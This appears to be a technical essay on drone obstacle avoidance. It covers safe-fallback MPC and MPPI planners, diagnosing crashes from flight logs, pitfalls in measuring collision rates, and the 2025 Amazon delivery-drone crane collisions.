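From a lidar scan, the controller builds a convex polygon that surrounds the drone and contains no lidar readings. It then plans two paths. The safe path must stay inside the polygon and end with the drone stopped. The exploiting path heads for the target as fast as possible and may leave the polygon after its first step, in case the next scan reveals more free space. Both paths start with the same command, and the drone carries out only that command before planning again.

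Sometimes no plan fits inside the new polygon, even though no obstacle has moved. The controller then goes back to the last polygon that worked. A solution must exist there, because the drone can follow the rest of its earlier safe path and wait at the end. Saccani and Fagiano use this argument to prove that the drone never hits an obstacle if the obstacles stay still and the drone moves exactly as its model predicts. If a person has walked into the old polygon since the scan, the proof no longer applies.

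In 100 simulated courses, the drone had no collisions, although its simulated motion differed slightly from the controller's model. It reached its target 6.8% sooner on average than when it planned a single path, but the solver took 12.6% longer. Each planning cycle took about 0.1 s, during which the example drone flies half a metre. *Multitrajectory Model Predictive Control for Safe UAV Navigation in an Unknown Environment* (Saccani, Cecchin and Fagiano, 2023) extended the method to cover bounded modelling errors and sensor noise, and tested it on a real drone outside the laboratory.

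Palladino and colleagues add a stop to MPPI. In the last part of each simulated path, a fixed braking rule replaces the random commands. This part must last at least

v/b + 2 arctan(b/g)/ω

seconds, where v is the top speed, b the braking rate, g the acceleration due to gravity and ω the fastest rotation rate. The first term is the time needed to lose speed, and the second allows for tilting and levelling out. If the example drone can rotate at 5 rad/s, the terms are 0.83 s and 0.22 s. The controller plans in steps of 0.1 s, so it rounds each term up and reserves 1.2 s of its three-second horizon for braking.

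The drone hovers if the averaged path ends with it still moving, if that path fails its collision check, or if all the simulated paths collide.

### A late obstacle in a guaranteed planner

SANDO, Kondo and colleagues' planner, contains no learned policy, but its flight records show in detail how replanning can fail. The proof that its planned paths are collision-free rests on five assumptions:

- No obstacle moves faster than a known limit.
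- The error in each obstacle's estimated position stays within a fixed allowance.
- No obstacle is larger than its estimated size.
- The drone follows its planned path exactly.
- Any moving obstacle that the tracking program has not detected is in space that the sensors have not observed.

The drone had no collisions in twelve real flights among moving obstacles, one of them a person walking at random. But not all the assumptions held. In the four flights where external cameras measured the obstacle's position, the average error was between 0.29 and 0.43 m, against an allowance of 0.3 m. Across all twelve flights, the drone's typical distance from its planned path was between 0.21 and 0.57 m. The drone still had room to spare in the four measured flights, as its centre never came within 1.33 m of the obstacle's.

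In another flight, among five moving obstacles, the tracking program first detected one obstacle only 1.2 s before the drone came closest to it. From then on, the planner had to avoid everywhere the obstacle could reach, which left little free space. Replanning failed on 78% of cycles over the next 2.5 s, compared with 6.6% during the rest of the flight. After each failure, the drone continued along its latest successful path. Because some attempts succeeded, it never flew for more than 0.68 s without a new plan, but at 2 m/s it would still travel 1.35 m in that time.

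The tracking program estimated that the centres of the drone and the obstacle came within 0.34 m of each other, close enough for the two to touch. They did not touch, so the estimate must have been wrong. The average failure rate for the flight was 21.5%, but an average does not show how concentrated the failures were, so a log should also record the longest time without a new plan.

SANDO lacks recursive feasibility, the guarantee that if a plan exists now, another will exist on the next cycle. If the drone reaches the end of its last path without finding a new one, it hovers there. The proof covers that position only until the planned period ends, and a moving obstacle may reach the drone after that.

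### When stopping is the wrong fallback

A drone that brakes to a hover can still be hit by an object that keeps flying towards it, so the drone has to move aside. Retracing its route is no safer if something else is approaching from behind.

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, because its wings produce lift only while it moves forward. It can circle instead, but at 6 m/s and a bank angle of 45 degrees, the turning radius is v²/g, or about 3.7 m, so it needs a clear circle more than 7 m across. It has to check that it can turn away before it enters a narrow space.

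*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulates several fallback manoeuvres in parallel on every cycle. It discards those that would break a safety constraint within the simulation horizon or leave no permitted command. From the rest, it selects the manoeuvre that leaves the widest range of commands available, then changes the drone's intended command as little as possible to fit that range. Kim and colleagues tested the method on a real quadrotor with virtual moving obstacles. The method cannot help if none of its manoeuvres works, and a manoeuvre that is safe over the horizon may still leave the drone with no safe way to continue.

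For each state of the vehicle, reachability analysis calculates V, the smallest clearance the vehicle will have from then on if it steers as well as possible under worst-case wind and other disturbances. If V is zero or less, a collision may be unavoidable.

For the example drone flying straight at a wall, ignoring latency and disturbances,

V = distance − v²/(2b) − 0.3 m

For a drone flying at 5 m/s toward a wall 3 m away, V is 0.62 m. At 2 m, V is −0.38 m, so the drone will hit the wall. If a tailwind could reduce braking by 1 m/s², V at 3 m would fall to 0.2 m.

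*DualGuard MPPI* (Borquez, Raus and colleagues, 2025) calculates V in advance from a known map and uses it twice in each cycle. While MPPI simulates its random command sequences, the program replaces a random command with the best escape command whenever V falls to zero, so every simulated path is safe. The program then checks V again before sending the averaged command, because an average of safe paths can still lead into an obstacle.

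They tested this on a simulated car that could steer but not brake, driving at a fixed 2 m/s among 40 obstacles. It reached its goal in 99 of 100 runs and never crashed, so a vehicle can be safe without being able to stop. But the method needs an accurate model and a map, and it requires a long calculation in advance, which makes it hard to use where the surroundings change quickly. A drone exploring an unfamiliar forest would not have a map or enough time for the calculation.

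### When every sampled path collides

MPPI usually avoids obstacles by adding a large penalty to paths that hit them. This stops working when every sampled path hits something, because MPPI's weights depend only on differences in cost. Suppose two colliding paths cost 1 and 2 points before the penalty adds a million to each. With λ = 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, the same as if neither had collided. The controller then weights the colliding paths only by speed and smoothness, and raising the penalty makes no difference.

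This becomes more likely as the controller samples fewer paths. In the car simulation, MPPI with an obstacle penalty crashed in 50% of runs with 1,000 sampled paths, 69% with 250 and 89% with 60. DualGuard never crashed, and it still reached the goal in 96% of runs with 60 paths. The log should include the number of collision-free paths on each cycle, so engineers can see when it falls to zero.

Other terms in the objective can also outweigh a soft constraint when a safe plan exists. The log then shows a successful solve with a collision penalty above zero. Whether this happens depends partly on the shape of the penalty. Suppose each centimetre of margin the drone gives up lowers the other terms by up to 5 points. A penalty of 6 points per centimetre outweighs that saving, so the drone keeps its full margin. If the penalty instead grows with the square of the margin given up, it is close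 to zero for the first fraction of a centimetre, so the drone always gives up a little.

Dao and colleagues note that a suitable penalty of the first kind, called an exact penalty, enforces the original hard constraint whenever it can be satisfied. Engineers have to set the penalty's weight above the largest reduction in cost that violating the constraint could bring in flight, which is hard to know if a network supplies part of the cost.

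### Safe but stuck

A drone that is kept from colliding often fails to reach its destination. Borquez and colleagues also tested a simulated quadrotor that had ten seconds to cross a room containing ten spheres. The table gives the results of 100 runs with each controller.

| Controller | Reached goal | Ran out of time | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI with an obstacle penalty | 14 | 0 | 86 |
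| The same, with a reachability filter on the final command | 68 | 32 | 0 |
| DualGuard | 75 | 25 | 0 |

The filter on the final command prevented every collision. Correcting the simulated paths as well brought seven more runs to the goal. That difference could be chance, although the same change raised success from 80% to 99% in the car simulation. Some of the quadrotors that ran out of time may have been slow rather than permanently stuck.

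A deadlocked drone's log shows a speed near zero and no progress towards the goal, while the solver keeps finding valid plans. If a safety filter is causing the deadlock, the log also shows the filter cancelling the same policy command on every cycle.

Saccani and Fagiano use a temporary target to get the drone moving again. When an obstacle blocks the direct line to the goal, the controller finds the directions with the most free space in the lidar scan and picks the one that ends closest to the goal. It keeps this target until the drone arrives or the direct line clears. Without that rule, the drone might fly back and forth behind an obstacle as the better edge to fly around kept changing. A long dead end could still trap the drone, because the method uses a single scan and has no memory of earlier routes.

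### Obstacles missing from the plan

If an obstacle is missing from the controller's data, the log looks normal until the motion sensor records an impact. The solver succeeds and the calculated clearance is large. Engineers need the raw sensor data to find the cause. If the obstacle appears in the camera images but not on the map, the image-processing software missed it. If it is not in the images either, it was hidden, outside the field of view or too thin for the sensor to detect.

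Kondo and colleagues' planner succeeded in all 30 simulated flights, across three levels of difficulty, when it received the true positions of the obstacles. When it had to find them with a simulated depth camera, it succeeded in eight of ten flights at the easiest level, six at the middle level and four at the hardest. Most of the collisions happened because the software detected moving obstacles too late.

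Palladino and colleagues' controller allows for moving obstacles that may be hidden. It looks for places where the measured distance jumps by more than 2 m between neighbouring directions, which usually marks the edge of something that blocks the view. It then places a keep-out zone around that edge, with a radius of

safe distance + assumed speed × time ahead

At an assumed speed of 0.4 m/s, the radius grows by 1.2 m over the three-second horizon. In a simulation, an object moving at that speed came out from behind an obstacle. The drone hit it when using ordinary MPPI but flew around it when using the new controller.

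The extra caution slows the drone. In real flights around a single wall, it took 4.2 s to reach its goal instead of 2.5 s, though around a pillar the difference was only 0.16 s. Those flights included no moving obstacles. The assumed speed is also well below a person's walking speed of about 1.4 m/s. At that speed, the zone would grow by 4.2 m and could close off a narrow passage.

### Obstacles that are not there

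Sensor noise can put false obstacles on the map. These worsened the routes of Polevoy and colleagues' mapping planner, and one close to the drone can also leave MPC with no feasible solution. In the log, an obstacle appears in one reading and is gone from the next, and the drone brakes or swerves at the same moment.

The usual remedy is to wait for further readings, as FastPlanner does. The example drone flies 17 cm while it waits for each extra reading from a camera that takes 30 images a second, or 50 cm with a lidar that scans ten times a second. A map can also store the probability that each cell is occupied, which rises when a beam ends in the cell and falls when a beam passes through. Later readings then gradually erase false obstacles, but they can also erase a real twig when beams pass on either side of it.

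Thresholds involve a similar compromise. Palladino and colleagues' method counts only a jump of at least 2 m as an edge. This prevents noise from creating false edges, but the method can miss a shallower gap where a person could be standing.

### When the model is wrong

Even when MPC finds a valid plan on time, the drone can leave it because wind or a payload makes it move differently than the model predicts. To detect this, engineers compare the position each plan predicted for half a second ahead with the position the drone reached. Random differences suggest noise, but if the drone always ends up on the same side of the predicted position, something is missing from the model. For example, a gust that adds 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration moves the drone 12.5 cm off its path in half a second and 50 cm in a full second.

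A payload lengthens the braking distance. If it makes the example drone 20% heavier, the same thrust and tilt slow the drone at 5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², and stopping from 5 m/s takes 2.5 m instead of 2.08 m. The drone also sinks as it brakes, because the thrust no longer supports its full weight. If the model leaves out the time needed to tilt, the drone in the log follows the right path but is always late.

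Engineers can correct the model, or estimate its error in flight and add that to the margin. They can also plan for the worst disturbance within a set limit, as Borquez and colleagues do. A higher limit makes the drone more cautious, and the guarantee still doesn't hold if a gust exceeds it.

### When the learned part is out of its depth

A network that supplies MPC with a cost estimate or a starting plan may be reliable only in situations like those it was trained on. In Polevoy and colleagues' tests, the success rate fell from 90% to 3% when the search no longer started from the policy's draft plan.

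Bad cost estimates can be detected in the log. Suppose the network estimates a cost of 30 points for the rest of the flight, and the next two seconds add 10. The new estimate for the remainder should be about 20. If it is 35, and similar jumps keep occurring, the estimates are unreliable in that part of the flight.

A bad starting plan is a problem for MPPI because its samples are small variations on that plan. If the plan goes left round a tree and a new obstacle blocks the left side, most variations still go left. *MP-MPPI* (Mathisen, Vaaler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding precomputed manoeuvres to the random samples. These fly towards points up to 5 m away along each axis, so some samples go right, climb or turn back whatever the current plan is. In simulation, the drone avoided obstacles better than with ordinary MPPI. However, the controller may still choose the wrong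 manoeuvre if the network's cost estimate is wrong.

### When the plan arrives late

A valid plan is of little use if the drone has already flown past the point where it starts. Dao and colleagues measured how long their controllers took to calculate each command and replayed those delays in a simulation where a new command was due every 20 ms. The delays ended the flight early for three of the four MPC versions on a desktop computer and for all four on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. When the researchers limited the solver to 100 iterations, no command was late. But a solver that stops early may return a plan that breaks a constraint, so the program has to check the plan before the drone flies it.

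Simplifying the problem can also help. In the hardest simulated scenes, Kondo and colleagues kept the planning distance at 3 m but divided the free space into four regions instead of two. The average replanning time rose from 61 to 123 milliseconds, and successful flights fell from four out of ten to one out of ten. Ten flights are too few to be sure of the difference, but more complex problems also led to worse results in their other tests in those scenes.

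The log needs a time stamp for each image, each finished plan and each command that reaches the motors. It should also record the longest delay, because a low average can hide a single late command that caused a crash.

### Finding the cause

A crash is best investigated in the order the information travelled, from sensor data to map, plan, command and finally motion. The earliest fault is usually the one to fix. In SANDO's difficult flight, for example, the solver failed because the tracking program had detected an obstacle late, so a better solver would have helped little.

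| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to try | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver reports that no plan exists | Obstacle appeared too close, or policy too aggressive | Lower speed; a stopping path in every plan | Moving obstacles can block the stopping path |
| Large calculated clearance, then an impact | Obstacle hidden, out of view or undetected | Lower speed; keep-out zones around hidden space | Slower flight; narrow passages may close |
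| An obstacle appears in one reading and vanishes | Sensor noise | A second reading before mapping it | Later response to real obstacles |
| The drone keeps drifting to the same side of its predicted path | Wind, payload or a missing delay in the model | A corrected model or a larger margin | Disturbances can exceed the allowance |
| The estimated remaining cost keeps jumping | Network outside its familiar situations | More training there; extra manoeuvres in the search | A wrong cost can still favour a bad manoeuvre |
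| Valid plans, but late commands | Slow calculation | An iteration limit or a simpler problem | Less accurate or less flexible plans |
| Valid plans, but no progress | Deadlock or dead end | A temporary target | Long dead ends can still trap the drone |
| The solver succeeds with a collision penalty above zero | Soft constraint outweighed | An exact penalty with a higher weight | Cannot help if no safe plan exists |
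| No collision-free samples | Too few or too similar samples, or no escape left | More varied samples; a separate fallback | The fallback may also be unsafe |

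## Measuring collision rates and deciding whether a drone is safe enough

To decide whether a drone is safe enough to use, engineers need to know how often it is likely to crash. They usually estimate this from a few dozen real flights or a few thousand simulated ones. The estimate depends heavily on what they count, where they test and how many flights they make.

### What to count

In *ScanDreamer*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) test a learned policy that builds a map as the drone flies. Their scoring rules are typical of simulated tests. A flight succeeds if the drone comes within 1 m of its goal. It counts as a collision if the horizontal distance to an obstacle falls below 0.3 m, and as a timeout if the drone reaches the time limit, which is 60 to 150 s depending on the scene. The success, collision and timeout rates are the shares of flights with each outcome. A few flights fail because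 the drone leaves the permitted range of heights.

Other researchers use different limits. Azad and colleagues allowed 30 s and required the drone to come within 0.5 m of the goal. Zhang and colleagues, who added a CBF filter to a PPO policy, required it to come within 5 m.

Engineers can also record the minimum clearance, the smallest gap between the drone and any obstacle during a flight. If it falls below a chosen threshold without contact, the flight counts as a near miss. For a drone with a safety filter, they can record filter activity, the share of control steps in which the filter changed the policy's command.

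### How each measure can mislead

A drone's collision rate can fall because it hovers instead of flying to its goal. Gao and colleagues retrained NavRL, a PPO policy for avoiding moving obstacles, on their own scenes. Between 0.8 million and 2 million training steps, its collision rate fell from 37.1% to 16.7%, but its success rate rose only from 8.4% to 15.6%. After the longer training, the drone was hovering in place in 1,006 of the 1,055 flights that timed out. Of the flights that ended at either the goal or an obstacle, about half still ended at an obstacle.

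In Azad and colleagues' slowest scenario, a reference policy from another simulator collided in 2.7% of flights but reached the goal in only 1.4%. Nearly all the other flights timed out.

The success rate treats a crash and a late arrival as equally bad. A drone that runs out of time in 10% of flights gets the same 90% success rate as one that hits a tree in 10% of flights. The timeout rate depends on the time limit, so a drone that needs 35 s to arrive fails under a 30 s limit and succeeds under a 60 s one.

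The collision count depends on the collision radius. Suppose that in five flights, the smallest distances from the example drone's centre to an obstacle are 0.22, 0.27, 0.29, 0.33 and 0.50 m. With the drone's real collision radius of 0.3 m, three of the five flights end in a collision. If the test program uses 0.25 m, as Azad and colleagues' did, it counts only one collision. If it checks only whether the drone's centre enters an obstacle, it counts none. Engineers can still compare two policies fairly if both fly with the same radius, but they can't compare either collision rate with one from a test that used a larger radius.

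Minimum clearance can show that a flight was dangerous even if the drone didn't collide with anything, but an average can hide that danger. Pochobradský and colleagues, whose MPPI planner checks paths against the latest depth image, flew a real drone past seven pylons. The table gives the distances they measured in 26 collision-free flights.

| Speed | Flights | Average minimum distance | Smallest distance in any flight |
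|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 6 | 0.56 m | 0.44 m |
| 7 m/s | 5 | 0.34 m | 0.24 m |
| 10 m/s | 15 | 0.38 m | 0.18 m |

Judging by the averages, 10 m/s was slightly safer than 7 m/s, but the closest pass happened at 10 m/s. A gap of 0.18 m is reasonable if it is measured from the drone's body, but if it is measured from the centre, a drone 0.35 m wide, like the one in the paper's simulations, would have cleared the pylon by about half a centimetre.

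Near misses are more common than collisions, so fewer flights can be enough to estimate how often they happen. But the count depends on what distance qualifies as a near miss. A drone flying through a dense forest may come within 1.5 m of a tree on every flight, while passing that close to a building in an open field could be a sign of trouble.

Low filter activity may mean that the policy rarely commands anything dangerous, or that the filter fails to detect danger. If the camera misses a branch, the drone can hit it while filter activity is zero. Filter activity can also be 100% without a collision, as when a drone hovers safely in front of a tree while the filter repeatedly cancels the same command.

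### Per flight, per kilometre or per hour

Suppose the example drone makes 40 m flights through a forest at 5 m/s and collides in 1% of them. A slower drone makes the same flights at 2 m/s and also collides in 1%.

| | At 5 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 100 flights | 1 | 1 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Collisions per hour of flight | 4.5 | 1.8 |

If two drones are equally likely to hit a tree on a given trip, but the faster one makes two and a half times as many trips per hour, it looks two and a half times as dangerous per hour. An hourly collision rate also falls if the drone spends part of each hour hovering in open air. An hourly rate suits a drone whose job is to stay airborne, such as one that watches a building site. For deliveries, a rate per flight or per kilometre is more useful.

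A collision rate per flight means little without the length of the flight. Zhang and colleagues' indoor course was 15 m long. A drone that collided in 10% of flights over that distance would collide in about 25% of flights over 40 m, if the risk per metre stayed the same.

The number of obstacles matters as much as the distance. In Pochobradský and colleagues' simulated forest, trees 0.6 m thick stood at random along a 40 m route, averaging one per 25 m². A drone 0.35 m wide that flew straight ahead would hit any tree whose centre was within about 0.48 m of its line. On average, 1.5 trees are that close, but about one route in five has none, so the drone could fly it without avoiding anything. The real pylons stood about twice as densely, at one per 12 m².

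To compare two drones, engineers need to match the obstacles, the distance and the speed. Azad and colleagues therefore reran four scenarios with matched speed commands. Matching the commands may not be enough, because a policy can fly much slower than commanded, as the one from *Back to Newton's Laws* did in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Comparisons across papers are even weaker. In simulation, Pochobradský and colleagues' planner completed every flight at up to 11 m/s, but they took the other methods' success rates from the original papers instead of rerunning those methods. Although they matched the tree density, one competing planner had a sensor range of 8 m, compared with 10 m for theirs.

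### How much a clean record proves

Pochobradský and colleagues made 42 real flights past the pylons in all, without a collision. That does not mean that the collision rate is zero. If a drone collides in a share p of its flights, and each flight is independent of the others, the chance of n flights in a row without a collision is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a true collision rate of 6.9%, a run of 42 clean flights has a 5% chance of happening. Any higher rate would make the run even less likely, so 6.9% is called the 95% upper bound. For n clean flights, the bound is

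1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n once n is more than about 30.

| Flights without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 42 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Zhang and colleagues' ten collision-free flights with a moving obstacle are compatible with a collision rate as high as 26%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 collision-free flights, or about 4,700 flights if one ends in a collision.

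Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how much the drone will fly. At that rate, a research drone making 200 flights a year would crash about once in five years, while a delivery company making 1,000 flights a day would average one crash a day. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 flights without a crash. Simulators can produce that many, but the result would apply only to the simulated drone, whose camera and wind may cause fewer problems than the real ones.

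### When flights are not independent

The formula assumes that flights are independent and represent the conditions in which the drone will be used. The 42 pylon flights fit neither assumption well. Twenty-six followed the same straight route past the same seven pylons, so they could not reveal a weakness that appears only with another layout. The flights also mixed several speeds. Taken alone, the 15 flights at 10 m/s give an upper bound of 18% on the collision rate, and the five listed at 7 m/s give 45%. Real trees can also block satellite positioning, which stayed accurate among the pylons.

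Simulated flights can overlap in the same way. Azad and colleagues flew 128 flights per scenario, eight in each of 16 scenes. If a scene contains an awkward gap, several of its eight flights may fail together. The correlation between flights in the same scene is 0 if their outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they always end the same way. With a correlation of 0.5, the 128 flights would give only as much information as 28 independent ones. The researchers avoided overstating their evidence by comparing the two policies' success rates across the 18 scenarios, instead of treating all 2,304 flights as independent. The improvement was still far too consistent to be chance.

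Choosing the best of many versions also makes the calculation unreliable. Suppose engineers train 20 policies that each succeed in 80% of flights, and test each one ten times. There is about a 90% chance that at least one completes all ten flights, even though it is no better than the others. Engineers need to pick a version first and then test it in new flights. If they later retrain the policy or change its filter, the old results no longer apply to the drone they are using.

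### Comparing two drones

In Polevoy and colleagues' tests with a real fixed-wing aircraft, a policy combined with MPC succeeded in eight of ten flights, and the policy alone succeeded in four of ten. If the two controllers were equally good, chance would divide the 12 successes at least this unevenly about one time in six (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.17).

If each controller flew the same ten layouts, a test that compares them layout by layout is more suitable. But even in the most favourable case, where the combination succeeded everywhere the policy did and in four more layouts, that test gives p = 0.125. Doubling the number of flights at the same success rates, to 16 of 20 against 8 of 20, would lower Fisher's p to about 0.02.

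Detecting a small difference in collision rate between two good drones takes far more flights than detecting a large defect. To have an 80% chance of telling a collision rate of 2% from one of 1%, engineers need about 2,300 flights with each drone. Few research groups can fly that many outside a simulator. A real-world test of ten or twenty flights can reveal a large defect but cannot rank two drones that both fly well.

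### How the choice of scenes changes the verdict

Gao and colleagues flew the released version of NavRL, with its original weights, through 1,560 simulated scenes in five groups. Their results show how much a policy's apparent performance can depend on the test scenes. The detour ratio in the table is the length of the shortest clear path divided by the straight-line distance to the goal.

| Group of scenes | Scenes | Typical detour ratio | NavRL's success rate | ScanDreamer's success rate |
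|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space with a few pillars | 100 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Six specific situations, such as a long wall or a narrow gap | 300 | 1.26 | 47.3% | 97.0% |
| New scenes of the kinds used to train ScanDreamer | 800 | 1.29 | 28.5% | 97.3% |
| The same kinds with more extreme dimensions | 140 | 1.47 | 27.9% | 89.5% |
| Mostly new kinds, such as spirals and dead ends | 220 | 2.74 | 8.6% | 94.4% |

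NavRL did as well as ScanDreamer in open space but failed more than 90% of the time among spirals and dead ends. Its overall success rate was 33.8%, but that figure depends on how many scenes of each kind the researchers included. If each kind of scene counted equally, the rate would be 42%.

NavRL failed mostly by running out of time, which happened in 54.5% of all flights, usually because the drone kept circling or flying back and forth over the same ground. It collided in 11.3%. AirDreamer, another learned policy in the study, collided in 28.8% of flights but reached the goal in 59.6%. NavRL is therefore the better choice by collision rate alone, even though AirDreamer reached the goal more often.

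The conditions were also unfamiliar to NavRL. It received distances calculated from ScanDreamer's map, and the program limited its speed. Its deployment rules kept the drone facing along the line from start to goal, so it had to fly detours sideways or backwards, and 172 of its 177 collisions happened while it was moving in a direction well away from where its camera pointed. ScanDreamer had trained on scenes from the same generator as most of the tests, and the simulator gave it an exact position for building its map. The retrained NavRL had no such mismatch between training and test conditions, but two million steps is a short training run for PPO. The results are good evidence that NavRL handles detours badly in this set-up, but weaker evidence about how the two methods would compare on a real drone.

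Zhang and colleagues reached a different verdict again with their benchmark. In its cluttered scenes, NavRL succeeded in 43% of flights at 3 m/s, 5% at 5 m/s, 3% at 7 m/s and none at 9 m/s. They attribute the decline to a mismatch between these scenes and the tidy ones NavRL was trained in. A success rate such as 43% is therefore incomplete without the scenes and speed used in the test.

### Measuring how difficult a course is

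Researchers can make results easier to compare by measuring the course as well as the drone. *AvoidBench* (Yu, de Croon and De Wagter, 2023) provides simulated tests with measures for both. One course measure is traversability, roughly the average distance a drone of a given size could fly in a straight line from a random position in a random direction before hitting something.

This distance is easy to estimate for trees at random positions. The example drone, with a radius of 0.3 m, hits a trunk of radius 0.2 m if the trunk's centre is within 0.5 m of its line of flight, so it sweeps a strip 1 m wide. On average, it would fly 25 m before hitting a tree in a forest with one tree per 25 m², 12 m with one per 12 m², and 4.5 m with one per 4.5 m², as in the denser of Karhunen and colleagues' forests. A larger drone sweeps a wider strip, so the same forest is less traversable for it.

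Zhang and colleagues ranked their four indoor courses by this measure, and their drone failed only in the two least traversable. For their simulated scenes, they used a simpler measure, the typical distance from a point in free space to the nearest obstacle, which ranged from 1.24 m in the easiest scenes to 0.49 m in the hardest.

Neither measure captures everything that makes a course difficult. A large room with a U-shaped trap in front of the goal can have high traversability, but a policy without memory can still fail there. *FlightBench* (2024) therefore uses three measures: how far obstacles restrict the space to fly in, how much they block the camera's view, and how much the path has to turn for its length. NavRL's results suggest that the detour ratio is also worth measuring.

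### Searching for scenes that cause failures

Random test scenes are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If one flight in 200 includes a kind of gap in which the drone crashes half the time, those gaps add 0.25 percentage points to its collision rate, but there is a 61% chance that 100 random flights would include none of them.

Engineers can instead have a program search for dangerous scenes. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) does this for PX4-Avoidance, a camera-based obstacle-avoidance program. Each scene has two box-shaped obstacles near a planned route, and ten numbers describe their sizes, positions and rotations. The search program scores each scene by the drone's minimum clearance and counts it as critical if that clearance is less than 1.5 m.

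Scoring each scene by how close the drone came to an obstacle guides the search toward crashes. A scene in which the drone passed an obstacle at 20 cm scores as closer to a crash than one in which it passed at 10 m, so the program can look for more scenes like the first. If the only results were "crash" and "no crash", the two scenes would score the same.

Running the full simulator for every candidate would take too long, so the researchers trained a small neural network to predict the clearance from the ten numbers. They used results from 2,716 simulated scenes, keeping a fifth of them to check the predictions. The search then has three stages:

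1. The program generates batches of random scenes 100 times and keeps those with the smallest predicted clearance.
2. In another 100 rounds, it replaces some of these with scenes that are less alike, as long as the predicted clearance stays below 1.5 m. Otherwise, the list might contain many copies of one failure.
3. It runs the remaining scenes in the full simulator to find out what the drone really does.

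On average, 42% of the scenes chosen this way were critical, compared with about 10% of random ones. The search needs only the scene and the resulting clearance, so it should work equally well on a learned policy.

To reuse the network on a new route, the program rotates and shifts part of the route until it lines up with the one used in training. This assumes the drone will behave the same way around the same arrangement of obstacles, but it may behave differently if it arrives at a different speed or from a different direction. Shrinah and colleagues found that the predictions carried over poorly to routes with different flight paths.

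The 42% includes flights that passed an obstacle at 1.4 m, and the program chose the scenes because they looked dangerous, so the figure is not a collision rate. To estimate how often the drone will crash in use, engineers also need to know how often it will encounter such scenes. Search is better suited to finding faults to fix before the random tests begin.

### Avoiding aircraft is a separate problem

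Skydio, a US manufacturer, lets pilots reduce the distance its drones keep from obstacles, for example to inspect a bridge up close. A collision rate measured at one distance setting therefore does not apply to another.

Aviation rules on avoiding collisions mostly concern other aircraft. In the United States, Part 107, the ordinary rules for small drones, requires a drone to give way to all other aircraft and normally requires the pilot or an observer to keep it in sight. In the European Union, Regulation 2019/947 similarly requires pilots of low-risk flights to watch the surrounding airspace and avoid crewed aircraft. For riskier flights, including most beyond the pilot's sight, the operator must assess how likely the drone is to meet an aircraft. The more likely an encounter is, the better the drone's means of detecting and avoiding aircraft must be.

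A drone can meet these requirements and still hit a tree. Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, and a drone with a receiver can detect them from kilometres away, but it can't detect trees or cranes this way. A depth camera can detect trees and cranes, but its range is too short for avoiding fast aircraft. If a light aircraft flies at 50 m/s towards the example drone, which is flying towards it at 5 m/s, they close the 6 m sensing range in 0.11 s, and the drone's latency takes up almost all of that time. A good record of avoiding trees is therefore no evidence that a drone can avoid aircraft, or the reverse.

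Amazon's delivery drones fly under separate permissions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2024), for deliveries in Tolleson, Arizona, refers to an exemption under section 44807 of US transport law, which gives the agency special authority over certain drones. The FAA has also proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. In November 2026, Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* described delivery companies as expanding ahead of those rules.

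### Two drones, one crane

On October 1, 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson. Nobody was injured. The timeline below comes from NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes records from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:58 | Ground crews scan the area's rooftops and find nothing in the way |
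| 7:30–8:00 | Workers raise a mobile crane about 2 km from the delivery centre |
| 9:47 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 9:49 | The first drone hits the crane's boom |
| 9:56 | The second drone leaves |
| 9:58 | The second drone hits the boom |

The planned route was about 61 m above the ground, and the crane's operator estimated that the boom reached about 60 m. The operator estimated that the drones hit the crane at 46 to 50 m, but the first drone's flight data showed it at about 61 m shortly before it reached the crane. The collisions happened in daylight, with calm wind and visibility of 10 miles. Ground crews normally scanned for obstructions in the morning and around midday, and the crane went up and both drones hit it between two scans.

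According to its record on NTSB Reports, the second drone left the delivery centre about seven minutes after the first hit the crane. Whatever Amazon knew about the first drone by then, it did not stop the second from flying the same way.

The NTSB's factual report establishes where the crane was, when it arrived and where the drones flew, but gives no probable cause. It does not describe the drones' obstacle-detection system, so it does not show whether either drone detected the crane, whether a learned component was responsible for detecting it, or whether that component failed. The accident is therefore not evidence for or against learned navigation.

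*NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume them the day after. According to the drone news site DroneDJ, Amazon said its own review had found no issue with the drones or their supporting technology, but it added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. The finding and the added inspections could be consistent if the drones worked as designed and the design relied on ground crews to find new obstacles, but the factual report does not establish that either.

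The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The facts support at least part of this argument. Both drones flew the same kind of route past a crane that the morning scan could not have found, so the collisions were not independent. They are closer to one event than two for estimating how often a new crane causes collisions, though the second is better evidence of how quickly the operation responds to a crash.

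Early explanations of drone crashes can be wrong. Flying magazine reports that two MK30 drones crashed during a software test in Oregon in December 2024 because of incorrect altitude readings. A news report blamed rain for interfering with the sensors, but the NTSB's final report found that no rain had fallen in the area that day.

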